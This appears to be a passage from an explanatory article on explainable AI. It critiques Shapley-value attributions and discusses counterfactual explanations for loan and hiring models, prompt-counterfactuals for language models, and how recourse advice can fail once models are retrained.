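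The nuSHAP tool estimates the corrected scores. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee could still fail on other inputs. The nuSHAP paper compares the tool's rankings of the most important features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0 on images of handwritten digits, about 0.2 on a dataset of Connect Four positions, and 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, so the paper's report of "essentially no correlation" is an overstatement. The comparison shows that the choice of v(S) often matters in practice, but not which ranking is more useful.

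Averaging can also hide a feature's harmful effect. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) studies features that lower the correct class's score in a complete image but may raise it when most of the image is missing. Suppose a red marker adds 3 to an image's "cat" score when everything else is blank, and this effect falls steadily to −1 as the rest of the image appears. The marker's Shapley value is the average, +1, even though removing it from the complete image would raise the score. The paper compares Shapley values with the *least core*, which divides the score so that every group of features gets at least what it would score alone, minus the smallest allowance that makes this possible. In this example, the marker would get at most −1 plus that allowance. However, the least core usually permits many divisions, so an analyst still needs a rule for choosing one.

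### Why does breakfast seem to prevent diabetes?

Correlations between inputs can reverse the sign of an attribution. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. Her glucose reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 if she has it and 0 if not. In this example 15% of patients have diabetes, the average breakfast contains 60 units of carbohydrates, and what people eat has nothing to do with whether they have the disease.

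Now consider two patients who both have a glucose reading of 130. Based on the reading alone, the probability of diabetes is 18%. The best possible prediction also uses breakfast, and from the example's equation one can work out the conditional Shapley values:

| Carbohydrates | Probability of diabetes | Attribution to carbohydrates | Attribution to glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 87% | +0.34 | +0.37 |
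| 80 | 1% | −0.08 | −0.06 |

The large breakfast accounts for the high glucose reading, so there is no need to suspect diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but both affect glucose, so they become correlated among people with the same reading, which statisticians call collider bias.

The negative attribution describes the prediction correctly, because for a given reading the probability of diabetes falls as carbohydrates rise. It misleads only someone who takes it as a fact about the world and concludes that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. That mistake is easy to spot because the conclusion is absurd. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index gets negative Shapley values for type 2 diabetes, although it is associated with a higher risk. A researcher looking for new risk factors might not notice an error like that.

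Their correction, cc-Shapley, treats the feature under study differently from the features that serve as its context. For a feature Xⱼ and a set S of other features, it replaces the usual difference in expected outcomes with

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The calculation treats the context features as if someone had set them instead of observing them. If someone had set the patient's glucose reading to 130 by hand, the reading would not be evidence about diabetes, and her breakfast would not explain it. Carbohydrates therefore get an attribution of 0. Glucose keeps its attribution, because knowing what the patient ate helps a doctor interpret her reading. In the second simulation, the correction makes the attribution for a high body mass index positive.

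The corrected values no longer sum to the difference between a patient's probability of diabetes and the average. For the patient with the smaller breakfast, the probability is 0.72 above the average of 0.15, but glucose gets 0.37 and carbohydrates get 0. The method also requires the correct causal graph, which researchers rarely have, and two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a context. Martin and Haufe tried it on at most eight features and acknowledge that it does not scale in its present form. Adding causal information is not enough by itself. Martin and Haufe find that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still make carbohydrates look protective, because those values explain the model's prediction and not the disease.

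### Alice and Bob at the same bank

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that checks the credit of 90% of men but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it does not check. Women who pass the check are still rejected 10% of the time, and men who fail it still get the loan 5% of the time. Half of the applicants are women, and half have bad credit. The bank rejects Alice and Bob, who both have bad credit.

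| | Alice: gender | Alice: credit | Bob: gender | Bob: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value for the rejection | 0.107 | 0.174 | −0.107 | 0.343 |
| Change in the chance of approval if only this feature changed | +0.045 | +0.180 | −0.045 | +0.855 |
| Probabilistic causal impact | 0.263 | 0.199 | 0.019 | 0.119 |

Gender gets a SHAP value of the same size for both applicants, even though the bank probably rejected Alice for being a woman, without looking at her credit, and checked Bob's credit because he is a man. Bob most likely failed that check. The signs correctly differ, since being a woman makes rejection more likely and being a man makes it less likely. But the sizes match only because half of the applicants are women. If 20% were women, gender would get 0.17 for Alice and −0.04 for Bob, even though the bank would treat them both the same way as before.

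Urbaniak and colleagues also object that SHAP ranks Alice's credit above her gender. To compute their own score, probabilistic causal impact, they check whether the outcome depends on a feature when certain other facts are held as they actually were, and they average over different choices of those facts. Suppose the bank did not check Alice's credit, as is likely. If we hold fixed that she did not fail a check, being a man would have given her a 90% chance of the loan, while better credit would have made no difference. When the score includes cases with such facts held fixed, gender ranks above credit for Alice, and gender matters much more for her than for Bob. Without those cases, credit ranks higher, at 0.240 against 0.210 for gender.

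SHAP's ranking is not obviously wrong, however. Good credit would have raised Alice's chance of approval by 18 percentage points and being a man by only 4.5, as the second row of the table shows. Credit therefore ranks first if she wants to know what would have helped her most, though gender probably ranks first if she wants to know what led to her rejection. Urbaniak and colleagues decided in advance that a good method should rank gender first, so their score's agreement with that ranking is not independent evidence for the score. The score also needs a full causal model of the bank's procedure, including the credit check, while SHAP needs only the inputs and the output.

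### Different answers on different runs

All of these problems would remain even if programs calculated Shapley values exactly. Programs usually estimate them from a random sample of comparison cases, so the explanation for the same decision can also differ between runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on the same rejected loan applicant with the same model. The first run gave the top three reasons as the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. The second gave savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

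To find out how common this is, they explained each prediction five times, each time using 100 randomly chosen comparison cases. For a neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important feature differed between two runs 42.9% of the time. A sampling method designed to choose more representative cases reduced this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, one about German borrowers and one about diabetes, the most important feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs. On those datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than drawing new comparison cases did.

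By a standard measure of distance, almost none of the differences in attributions between runs exceeded the researchers' threshold for a notable change. But tiny changes are enough to reorder features with nearly equal attributions, and a rejected applicant typically sees only the top few. The original lender's applicant would not have this problem. If she were compared with 100 random members of the pool, her attribution for the default would typically vary by about 0.04 around its average of 0.73, far above the 0.06 for each of the other flags.

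An explanation can be unstable even when the model is confident. On the Give Me Some Credit data, explanations of predictions above 90% or below 10% were sometimes less stable than those of predictions near 50%. A stable explanation can also be inaccurate. A common shortcut replaces the comparison cases with a few typical ones found by K-means clustering. Repeated runs then agree much more closely, but on a different answer from the one calculated with all the training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, 89% of the lists of top three features differed notably from the full-data lists, compared with 6% for random sampling.

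Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation and reporting how much the results vary. They note that a single run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs would take five days. Each run takes about ten seconds per borrower, so a lender that has to explain one rejection could do all five in under a minute.

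## How does a counterfactual explanation explain one decision?

An applicant who learns that high debt accounts for 1/6 of her denial still does not know whether the lender would have approved her without it. A counterfactual explanation answers that question, and anyone who can run the model can check the answer.

### From deleted words to changed numbers

The method began with document classification. Advertisers want to keep their ads off adult websites, so they use classifiers that sort web pages by the words on them, and someone may need to know why a particular page was classified as adult. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), Martens and Provost define an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the predicted class, and they look for sets that contain no unnecessary words.

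Deleting works for words but not for income, since nobody has "no value" for income. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, therefore change values instead of removing them. In their example, a bank denies a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000, with everything else the same. To find such a value, a program solves

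min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the original input, and x′ is the changed input that the program is looking for.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, and y′ is the desired output. Their squared difference is 0 when the changed input gets exactly the desired output.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs.
- λ sets how much a wrong output counts compared with distance. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

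The search for a counterfactual uses the same kind of optimizer that fits a neural network's weights to data during training, but it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. The optimizer can get stuck on a solution that is only better than similar ones, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

They suggest the distance Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ. The median absolute deviation, MADₖ, is how far a typical person is from the median of feature k. If a typical applicant's income is $20,000 away from the median, a raise of $10,000 adds 0.5 to the distance.

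### The search at the lender

The original lender's model has only three yes-or-no flags, so a program can try removing them, starting with the smallest sets. It needs four runs of the model, one with each flag removed and one with high debt and short history both removed. These runs find the applicant's two explanations, the default alone and the pair of high debt and short history. Every other set includes the default plus at least one flag that didn't need to be removed.

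Both explanations are minimal in Martens and Provost's sense, because removing only part of either would not change the decision. Wachter and colleagues use a stricter requirement: the explanation must come from the nearest input that gets a different decision. If each removed flag adds 1 to the distance, removing the default gives a distance of 1 and removing the pair gives 2, so only the default qualifies.

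The suggested weights do not work here because 80% of applicants have no default, so the median absolute deviation for that flag is 0 and the formula would divide by zero. With standard deviations instead, the default is still nearest, at a distance of 1/0.4 = 2.5, compared with 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4 for the pair. But if the lender gives a default a weight of 3 because it is so hard to undo, and the other flags a weight of 1 each, the pair becomes the nearest explanation.

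### A different distance, a different explanation

The choice of distance matters even more when features are numbers. Suppose an applicant is 5 points short at a lender that gives 2 points per unit of income and 1 point per unit of savings. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, review the usual distances, three of which give these answers:

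| Distance | Nearest change that gets the loan |
|---|---|
| Number of features changed (L0) | Any sufficient rise in income alone or savings alone |
| Sum of the changes (L1) | Income up by 2.5 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | Income up by 2 and savings up by 1 |

Wachter and colleagues found similar differences with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade point average, their entrance exam score and their race. For one Black student, the network predicted a below-average result. They asked what would have produced an average prediction:

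| | Grade point average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual student | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Nearest by squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Nearest by squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Nearest by absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first distance counts a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam point, so it leads to a grade point average of 5.3, which is impossible on a four-point scale. When race could take any numerical value, the program returned −0.3 for it, so the program had to try each race separately.

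All three answers change the student's race. With distances like these, an unnecessary change only moves an input farther from the original, so a nearest counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the model's prediction for this student depends on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a nearest counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The lender's nearest counterfactual, for example, removes only the default, although debt and credit history matter too.

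### What makes a counterfactual good?

Researchers commonly judge counterfactual explanations by six criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The changed input gets the desired decision | Removing only the high-debt flag |
| Proximity | The changed input is as close to the original as possible | Removing all three flags |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Small adjustments to 30 entries in a file |
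| Plausibility | The changed input could describe a real case | A grade point average of 5.3 |
| Actionability | The person could make the change | A different race |
| Diversity | Several explanations differ in substance | Two explanations that both raise income, by slightly different amounts |

Improving an explanation on one criterion often makes it worse on another. Validity alone is easy to achieve, since the lender approves anyone with a spotless file, but the closer a changed input stays to the original, the greater the risk that the decision stays the same. Two modest changes can give a shorter straight-line distance than one larger change, so minimizing that distance can make the explanation less sparse. Chou and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether the best counterfactual is the nearest one or a more distant one that a person could reach by a feasible path. Offering several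 different counterfactuals also reduces proximity, because none of the others can be closer than the nearest.

A counterfactual that is close to the original application, but not the closest possible, can mislead the applicant by including irrelevant changes. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives a hypothetical example that also switches the applicant's gender from female to male. The model ignores gender, but the applicant would think it was one of the reasons for the decision.

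Even a strict rule can leave many explanations. Suppose a lender checks ten flags and denies anyone with six or more, and an applicant has all ten. Removing any five flags gets her the loan, but removing four does not. There are 252 ways to choose five flags out of ten, so her denial has 252 explanations, all correct and equally close. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different explanations, partly because one alone may involve only facts they cannot change. Whoever picks the distance measure or the list decides which reasons an applicant sees.

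### Adversarial examples

An attacker can use the same search to fool a model. An adversarial example is an input, usually altered very slightly, that the model classifies wrongly. For instance, scattered dots around a handwritten 0 can make a classifier label it a 5. Wachter and colleagues call such an input "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent but say they differ in what their features mean to people. An applicant understands a change in income, but a change in the brightness of 200 pixels explains nothing to her. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent.

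Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are still different, because only an adversarial example has to be misclassified. He imagines a classifier that is never wrong. We could still ask what would turn a certain 3 into a 9, and the answer would be a picture of an actual 9. Nobody could fool this classifier, so it would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. This seems right to me as a matter of definition, but it leaves a practical problem.

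 The practical problem is telling them apart.

*What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has. Her ability to repay is the same as before, so the model has made a mistake. The paper describes adversarial examples as changes like this one, which alter the prediction but not the thing the model is trying to predict. Anyone can check this for a handwritten digit by looking at the picture, but for a loan we would have to know whether the person in the changed file would repay, which we can't learn by running the model. A lender could therefore give applicants adversarial examples as explanations without realizing it. These explanations would still be true of the model, and a developer would want to know that pets affect loan decisions.

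### When the answer is valid

A counterfactual explanation holds for one fixed version of a model. If the original lender starts denying loans at 4 points instead of 5, removing the default still gets the applicant approved, but removing the other two flags no longer does.

A counterfactual explanation also needs a clear decision to reverse. An insurance premium is an amount, so an analyst must first choose a target, such as a premium below $1,000, and a different target may give a different explanation. The explanation shows what would have changed the decision, but not how much each feature contributed or what effect paying off a debt would have.

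### Explaining what a text generator writes

A language model that writes a news story makes no yes-or-no decision, and it may write a different story the next time. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, ask instead which parts of a prompt give the output a certain property, such as toxicity. They describe four obstacles and a way around each:

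| Obstacle | Solution |
|---|---|
| The output is a text, not a decision | A second model classifies the text |
| The prompt is ordered language, not a set of features | The analyst chooses the units, such as words or sentences |
| It is unclear what should replace a removed unit | Underscores mark the gap |
| The output varies from run to run | The program runs each prompt many times and compares an overall score with a threshold |

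For example, the old model GPT-2 usually wrote negative stories when the prompt asked for "a horrible short story about a dog". Without the word "horrible", the average sentiment over 100 stories became positive, but many stories were still negative, so the word explains the average sentiment but not the sentiment of every story.

The search works much like the one at the lender:

1. Run the original prompt several times and compute the score. Stop if it does not exceed the threshold.
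2. Mask each unit separately, run the altered prompt equally often, and record the new score.
3. Accept every unit whose masking brings the score below the threshold.
4. Combine the remaining units into sets, and test small sets first. Accept a set if it brings the score below the threshold, and skip any larger set that contains it.
5. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

Goethals and colleagues tried this on two small models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, in three case studies. In the first, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a word counted as an explanation if masking it made fewer than 5 of 10 stories right-leaning. The second looked for words that led to toxic text in at least 5 of 100 runs, and the third for sentences that made stories negative. They then used OLMo to test whether the explanations were useful:

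| Case study | Using the explanations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning stories | 49.8% for new headlines with many words from the explanations | 38.3% for random headlines |
| Right-leaning stories | 31.4% after replacing those words with synonyms | 49.8% for the same headlines before |
| Toxic text | 3.0% for prompts built from words in the explanations | 2.3% for prompts built from words in toxic prompts |
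| Negative stories (average score, originally 0.39) | 0.28 after rewording the sentences in the explanations | 0.31 after rewording random sentences |

The political results are the strongest, but the synonym test lacks a control in which other words are replaced. The sentiment study has such a control, and rewording random sentences produced most of the improvement. The toxicity test used 100 new prompts of each kind, so a difference of 0.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

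Ten runs per prompt are also too few to make individual explanations reliable. Suppose a ten-word headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time and no single word matters. Each masked version has a 17% chance of scoring below 5 out of 10, so there is an 84% chance that the search will accept at least one irrelevant word. Chance is less likely to explain some of the odder results. For a headline about a debate challenge to Donald Trump, masking the word "to" reduced OLMo's right-leaning stories from 8 in 10 to 1 in 10. Perhaps the underscores themselves changed how the model continued the text.

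Goethals and colleagues point out that the method finds no counterfactual when a model's output leans the same way whatever the prompt. This result is useful because it shows that the cause is in the model.

### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

The search takes a lot of computation. For a ten-word headline, the program needs 110 stories before it has tested any pair of words. Asking a language model what would have changed its answer would take much less computation.

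*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models can give counterfactual explanations of their own predictions. The models predicted whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease, using two to four features. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of features, about 1,600 to 1,920 per task, so they knew the nearest counterfactual exactly. They then asked the model to revise each case so that its own prediction would change. In a separate test, they asked for the smallest revision that would change it.

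These are the results for OpenAI's o3. Excess distance is how much farther than necessary the valid revisions went, on a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data.

| Task | Any revision: valid | Any revision: excess distance | Smallest revision: valid | Smallest revision: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
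| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

When o3 could make any revision, it often made an extreme one. To push a house above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. This is valid but reveals almost nothing about where the model's prediction changes. When o3 had to make the smallest revision, it usually changed too little, and the prediction stayed the same. The other models had the same problem. On average, the seven models found the exact nearest counterfactual 3% of the time when any revision was allowed and 15% when they were asked for the smallest.

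In a separate test, o3 picked the closest of four options correctly in all 1,000 trials, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Mayne and colleagues suspect that the models do not predict their own behavior. They read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no attempt to do so. Telling that model to predict its own answers step by step raised the share of valid revisions on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

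In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, to change their own predictions by making minimal edits to movie reviews and to short texts in a logic task. Larger models succeeded more often. On the reviews, the smallest LLaMA model's edits changed its prediction 4% of the time, and the largest LLaMA model's edits did so 89% of the time. Across all the tests, each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

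This does not contradict Mayne and colleagues, because an edit that turns "dull" into "engaging" can go far beyond what was needed. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, not whether a smaller edit would have worked. They also asked the models to list the decisive words before editing. This usually made the edits smaller, but it raised the share of successful edits over the basic prompt in only 11 of 20 comparisons. It lowered that share for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

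The models in both studies are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the percentages may be out of date. With any model, checking validity takes only one run of the edited text in a new conversation, but checking that no smaller edit would have worked requires a search.

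## What goes wrong when people act on a counterfactual explanation?

When a lender tells an applicant "we would have approved you without the high-debt flag", it is making a claim about its model. The applicant will probably hear "pay off your debt and we will approve you", which is a prediction about her next application. Researchers call such advice recourse. The advice can fail even if the claim about the model is true, because the advice also depends on three other assumptions.

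Acting on a counterfactual explanation assumes that the applicant can make the change, but nobody can undo a past default or become younger. It also assumes that her other features will stay the same, or change in ways the lender has foreseen. Suppose a different applicant at the original lender has a default and high debt but a long credit history. The lender denies her because she has 5 points, and she would get the loan without the high-debt flag. If she pays off the debt and closes her oldest account, she loses that flag but gains the one for a short history. She ends up with 5 points again, so the lender still denies her.

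The last assumption is that the lender will still use the same model when she reapplies. Lenders routinely retrain their models, and the new training data may include people who followed the old advice.

Approval may not help her either. If she has changed her file without becoming better able to repay, she may default on the new loan.

### Three kinds of recourse

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a company that screens applicants for a software engineering job. Its model has learned that good candidates often have either a master's degree in the subject or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The degree is a cause of being qualified, because students learn from it. GitHub activity is an effect, because skilled programmers tend to share more code. But an applicant can use a tool that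 posts a small change to GitHub every day, which increases her activity without improving her skills.

The company could compute its advice to a rejected applicant in three ways:

- A counterfactual explanation is the changed input x′ that minimizes c(x, x′), subject to L̂(x′) = 1.
- Causal recourse is the action a that minimizes c(x, a), subject to P(L̂(Xᵖ) = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse is the action a that minimizes c(x, a), subject to P(Lᵖ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

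Here x is the applicant's current features, Xᵖ is her features after she acts, and c is her cost of making the change. L̂ = 1 means the model accepts her, and Lᵖ = 1 means she really is qualified after acting. The company chooses t, the minimum probability of success for its advice.

Causal recourse, unlike a counterfactual explanation, accounts for how changing one feature affects others. The applicant was 5 points short at a lender that gives 2 points per unit of income and 1 point per unit of savings. The counterfactual with the smallest total change raises her income by 2.5 units. But if she saves half of any extra income, a raise of 2 units is enough, because it adds 4 points from income and 1 from savings.

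Both methods aim only at acceptance, so both may recommend the GitHub tool. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup proposed the third method in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022). They trace the problem to features that predict an outcome without causing it. For example, certain keywords may be more common in the CVs of qualified people, but adding them to a CV makes nobody more qualified. Improvement-focused recourse would never recommend the GitHub tool, because the tool doesn't make the applicant more qualified. It would recommend the degree if the degree is likely enough to make her qualified. If she becomes qualified, an accurate model will usually accept her.

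### Advice that fails because people follow it

Earlier studies cited by König and colleagues found that recourse can fail when the data change over time or between regions, and even when developers retrain a model on the same data. König and colleagues examine a case where the advice itself changes the data. If only one applicant uses the GitHub tool, she will probably get an interview, but if many use it, GitHub activity no longer indicates skill. The retrained model then gives that activity less weight, and the company rejects applicants who followed its advice.

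They call recourse *performatively valid* if the best possible retrained model would also accept everyone the original model would accept, whatever the mix of old and new applicants in its training data. They prove that recourse has this property if, once we know an applicant's new features, knowing whether she acted on advice doesn't help predict whether she is qualified. In the hiring example, this means that a degree earned on the company's advice must be as good a sign that someone is qualified as any other degree.

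If no hidden factor affects several of the variables at once, recourse can be invalid only if the advice changes an effect of the outcome or depends on such an effect.

#### Advice that changes an effect

The GitHub tool is an example of advice that changes an effect, but König and colleagues work out the mathematics with another example, a patient who asks to leave a closed psychiatric facility for a day. The decision depends on a general assessment and a short examination of the patient's mood that day. Suppose higher scores are better on both, and the model approves anyone whose scores add up to at least 0. A patient with a general score of −1 can then get approval by giving different answers that raise her examination score to 1.

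A patient who answers honestly and scores −1 and 1 has a 50% chance of being safe to go out, which is just enough for approval. If a patient changed her answers to get these scores, the examination is uninformative, and her general score alone gives her a 16% chance of being safe. In any mixture of the two kinds of patient, the average chance is below 50%, so a retrained model rejects everyone with these scores, including those who answered honestly.

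#### Advice that depends on an effect

A company can cause the same problem by advising people to earn a real degree. In another example by König and colleagues, qualification depends on a degree and on autonomy, which the company cannot observe and which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55 without a degree, or above 0.45 with one. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are.

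The company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and everyone without a degree who is active on GitHub, all of whom are qualified. It rejects people who have no degree and aren't active on GitHub, and advises them to get a degree.

The rejected people all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less, and the degree qualifies only those above 0.45, which is 0.10/0.55, or 18%, of the rejected people. Once these previously rejected people make up a fifth of the applicants with degrees, the qualified share of applicants with degrees falls to 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 18%, or about 48%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree.

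In this example, the company used missing GitHub activity to identify people with low autonomy. Its advice then made those people look like everyone else with a degree, even though nobody cheated.

In this example, the recommendation also depends on whether recourse relies on an average or an individual effect. If everyone had a degree, 55% would be qualified, so a method that uses this average and requires a 50% chance of success would recommend the degree. A method that also accounts for the applicant's own lack of GitHub activity would not recommend it, because her chance with a degree would be only 18%.

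König and colleagues identify two conditions under which advice to change only causes stays valid. One is that the unobserved influences take new random values before the person reapplies, as when a patient's mood depends on the weather that day. The other is that a person's features give the same information about those influences before and after the change, as when the unobserved influences are simply added to the observed ones. Of the three methods, only improvement-focused recourse is certain to recommend changing only causes.

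### How much does retraining matter?

König and colleagues tested the methods in five artificial settings and one based on real data about college students' grades. In each simulation, rejected applicants followed the advice they were given exactly, and the researchers retrained the model on data in which a third of the cases came from these applicants.

In the college setting, the model's acceptance rate for applicants who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80 percentage points after retraining. In one artificial setting, the probability that someone with a given set of features was qualified fell by 70 to 100 percentage points. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates stayed the same in all six settings.

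These results show how badly advice can fail, but they don't measure how often it does. The experiment was designed so that the effect was easier to change than the cause, so the two methods that aim at acceptance always recommended changing the effect. If the cause had been easier to change, all three methods might have given similar advice. The applicants were also simulated, and real people may ignore advice or follow only part of it.

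Retraining does not happen only once, and Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens when a lender retrains again and again. One of their examples of gaming is opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. In their model, a lender gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, and the best action for an applicant is

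a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w,

where w is the list of weights, G describes how a change in one feature affects the others, C is the cost of changing each feature, and κ sets how strongly people respond. People put more effort into a feature if it is cheap to change, carries a lot of weight or improves other features that do. The applicant's own features do not appear in the formula, so everyone gets the same advice.

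After people act on the advice, the lender retrains the model, and the new weights lead to new advice. A model is *stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model again. With data on credit card clients in Taiwan, the simulated lender reached a stable model within a few rounds. With partly artificial loan data, it did not reach one when people responded strongly, so the advice to applicants would have kept changing. Adjusting the weights a little at a time worked better than fully retraining the model in each round.

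Avasarala and colleagues also compared their stable models with one that a lender had trained as if nobody would react to it. The stable models did better on the data collected after people reacted, and their advantage grew as the reactions became stronger. The evidence that the process settles down comes mostly from simulations, because the conditions in their proof held only for κ below about 10⁻⁸, where people barely react.

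In one test, nobody could change their savings directly, but savings still changed substantially because people changed other features that affect savings. A counterfactual explanation that holds savings fixed would leave out this change.

### What the safer method requires

Improvement-focused recourse requires a lender to know what causes people to repay, not only what predicts repayment. The individualized version needs a full structural causal model. König and colleagues also describe a version that needs only the causal graph, but it averages effects over people who share the features the action would not change. As in the degree example, that average can be wrong for the person asking.

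A lender may not even know the causal graph. In its records, people with more savings might repay more often, but this could be because savings help people through a bad month or because careful people both save and repay. In the second case, someone who builds up her savings on the lender's advice is unknowingly gaming the model. The model's training data may fit both explanations equally well.

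König and colleagues acknowledge that full causal knowledge is rarely available, and their guarantees assume no hidden common causes. Avasarala and colleagues also assume that the lender knows the causal model. In their experiments, they started from a given graph and used regression to estimate the strength of each link.

Another way to protect applicants is to remove effects such as GitHub activity from the model. Nobody would then have a reason to fake them, but König and colleagues warn that the model could become much less accurate. Improvement can also take an applicant far longer than gaming, since a degree takes years and the GitHub tool takes minutes. Sometimes the lender has no advice to give, because no action within the applicant's reach is likely enough to make her qualified.

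### Would an office plant raise Tom's salary?

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation when nobody has offered it as advice. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend called Tom, who wants a higher salary. They chose nine features:

- two that plausibly affect salary: education and working in the public or private sector
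- others with little obvious connection to it, such as owning an office plant or a smart watch
- others that are more likely to result from a high salary, such as wearing expensive clothes or renting a penthouse

The first experiment divided 93 people into three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. The prediction group learned that an AI system used these features and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The explanation group also got a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, whether they expected people with each feature to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary.

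| Comparison | Expect people with the feature to earn more | Recommend it to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction group against control | Higher (p = 0.03) | No clear difference (p = 0.74) |
| Explanation group against prediction group | No clear difference (p = 0.36) | Higher (p < 0.001) |

The counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend a change, but did not make them think the features were noticeably better predictors of salary. The system in the story has no influence on Tom's pay, so buying a plant just to change its output would be pointless. If people recommend buying one anyway, that suggests they mistakenly believe it would affect his pay. The explanations did not significantly affect recommendations to change education or sector, which people already tended to make.

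The effect was small, and the experiment cannot show that the counterfactual form of the explanation caused it. The explanation group learned that each feature could change the prediction, while the prediction group was told that it did not know how much each feature mattered. Another kind of explanation with the same information, such as a feature attribution, might have had the same effect.

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people and gave half of them a warning. In the explanation group, those who were warned read that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. The explanation group was again more willing than the prediction group to recommend changes when there was no warning, but its willingness fell with the warning (p = 0.01) to about the prediction group's level.

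However, Tešić and Hahn found in pairwise comparisons that people who got both the explanations and the warning were still more willing to recommend changes than people who had heard nothing about AI. Seeing only a prediction also made people more willing in this experiment, and the warning did not clearly reduce that effect.

### Do people understand the model better?

Counterfactual explanations can also teach people something true. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 people predict the decisions of a simulated app that determines whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Another saw causal statements, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A control group saw only the decisions. Participants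 first practiced with feedback and then made predictions without help.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal statements | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decisions only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals made people only about 5 percentage points more accurate at predicting decisions than seeing the decisions alone. They did not help significantly more than causal statements, although people liked and trusted them more. An applicant's trust in an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how well she could predict the lender's next decision.

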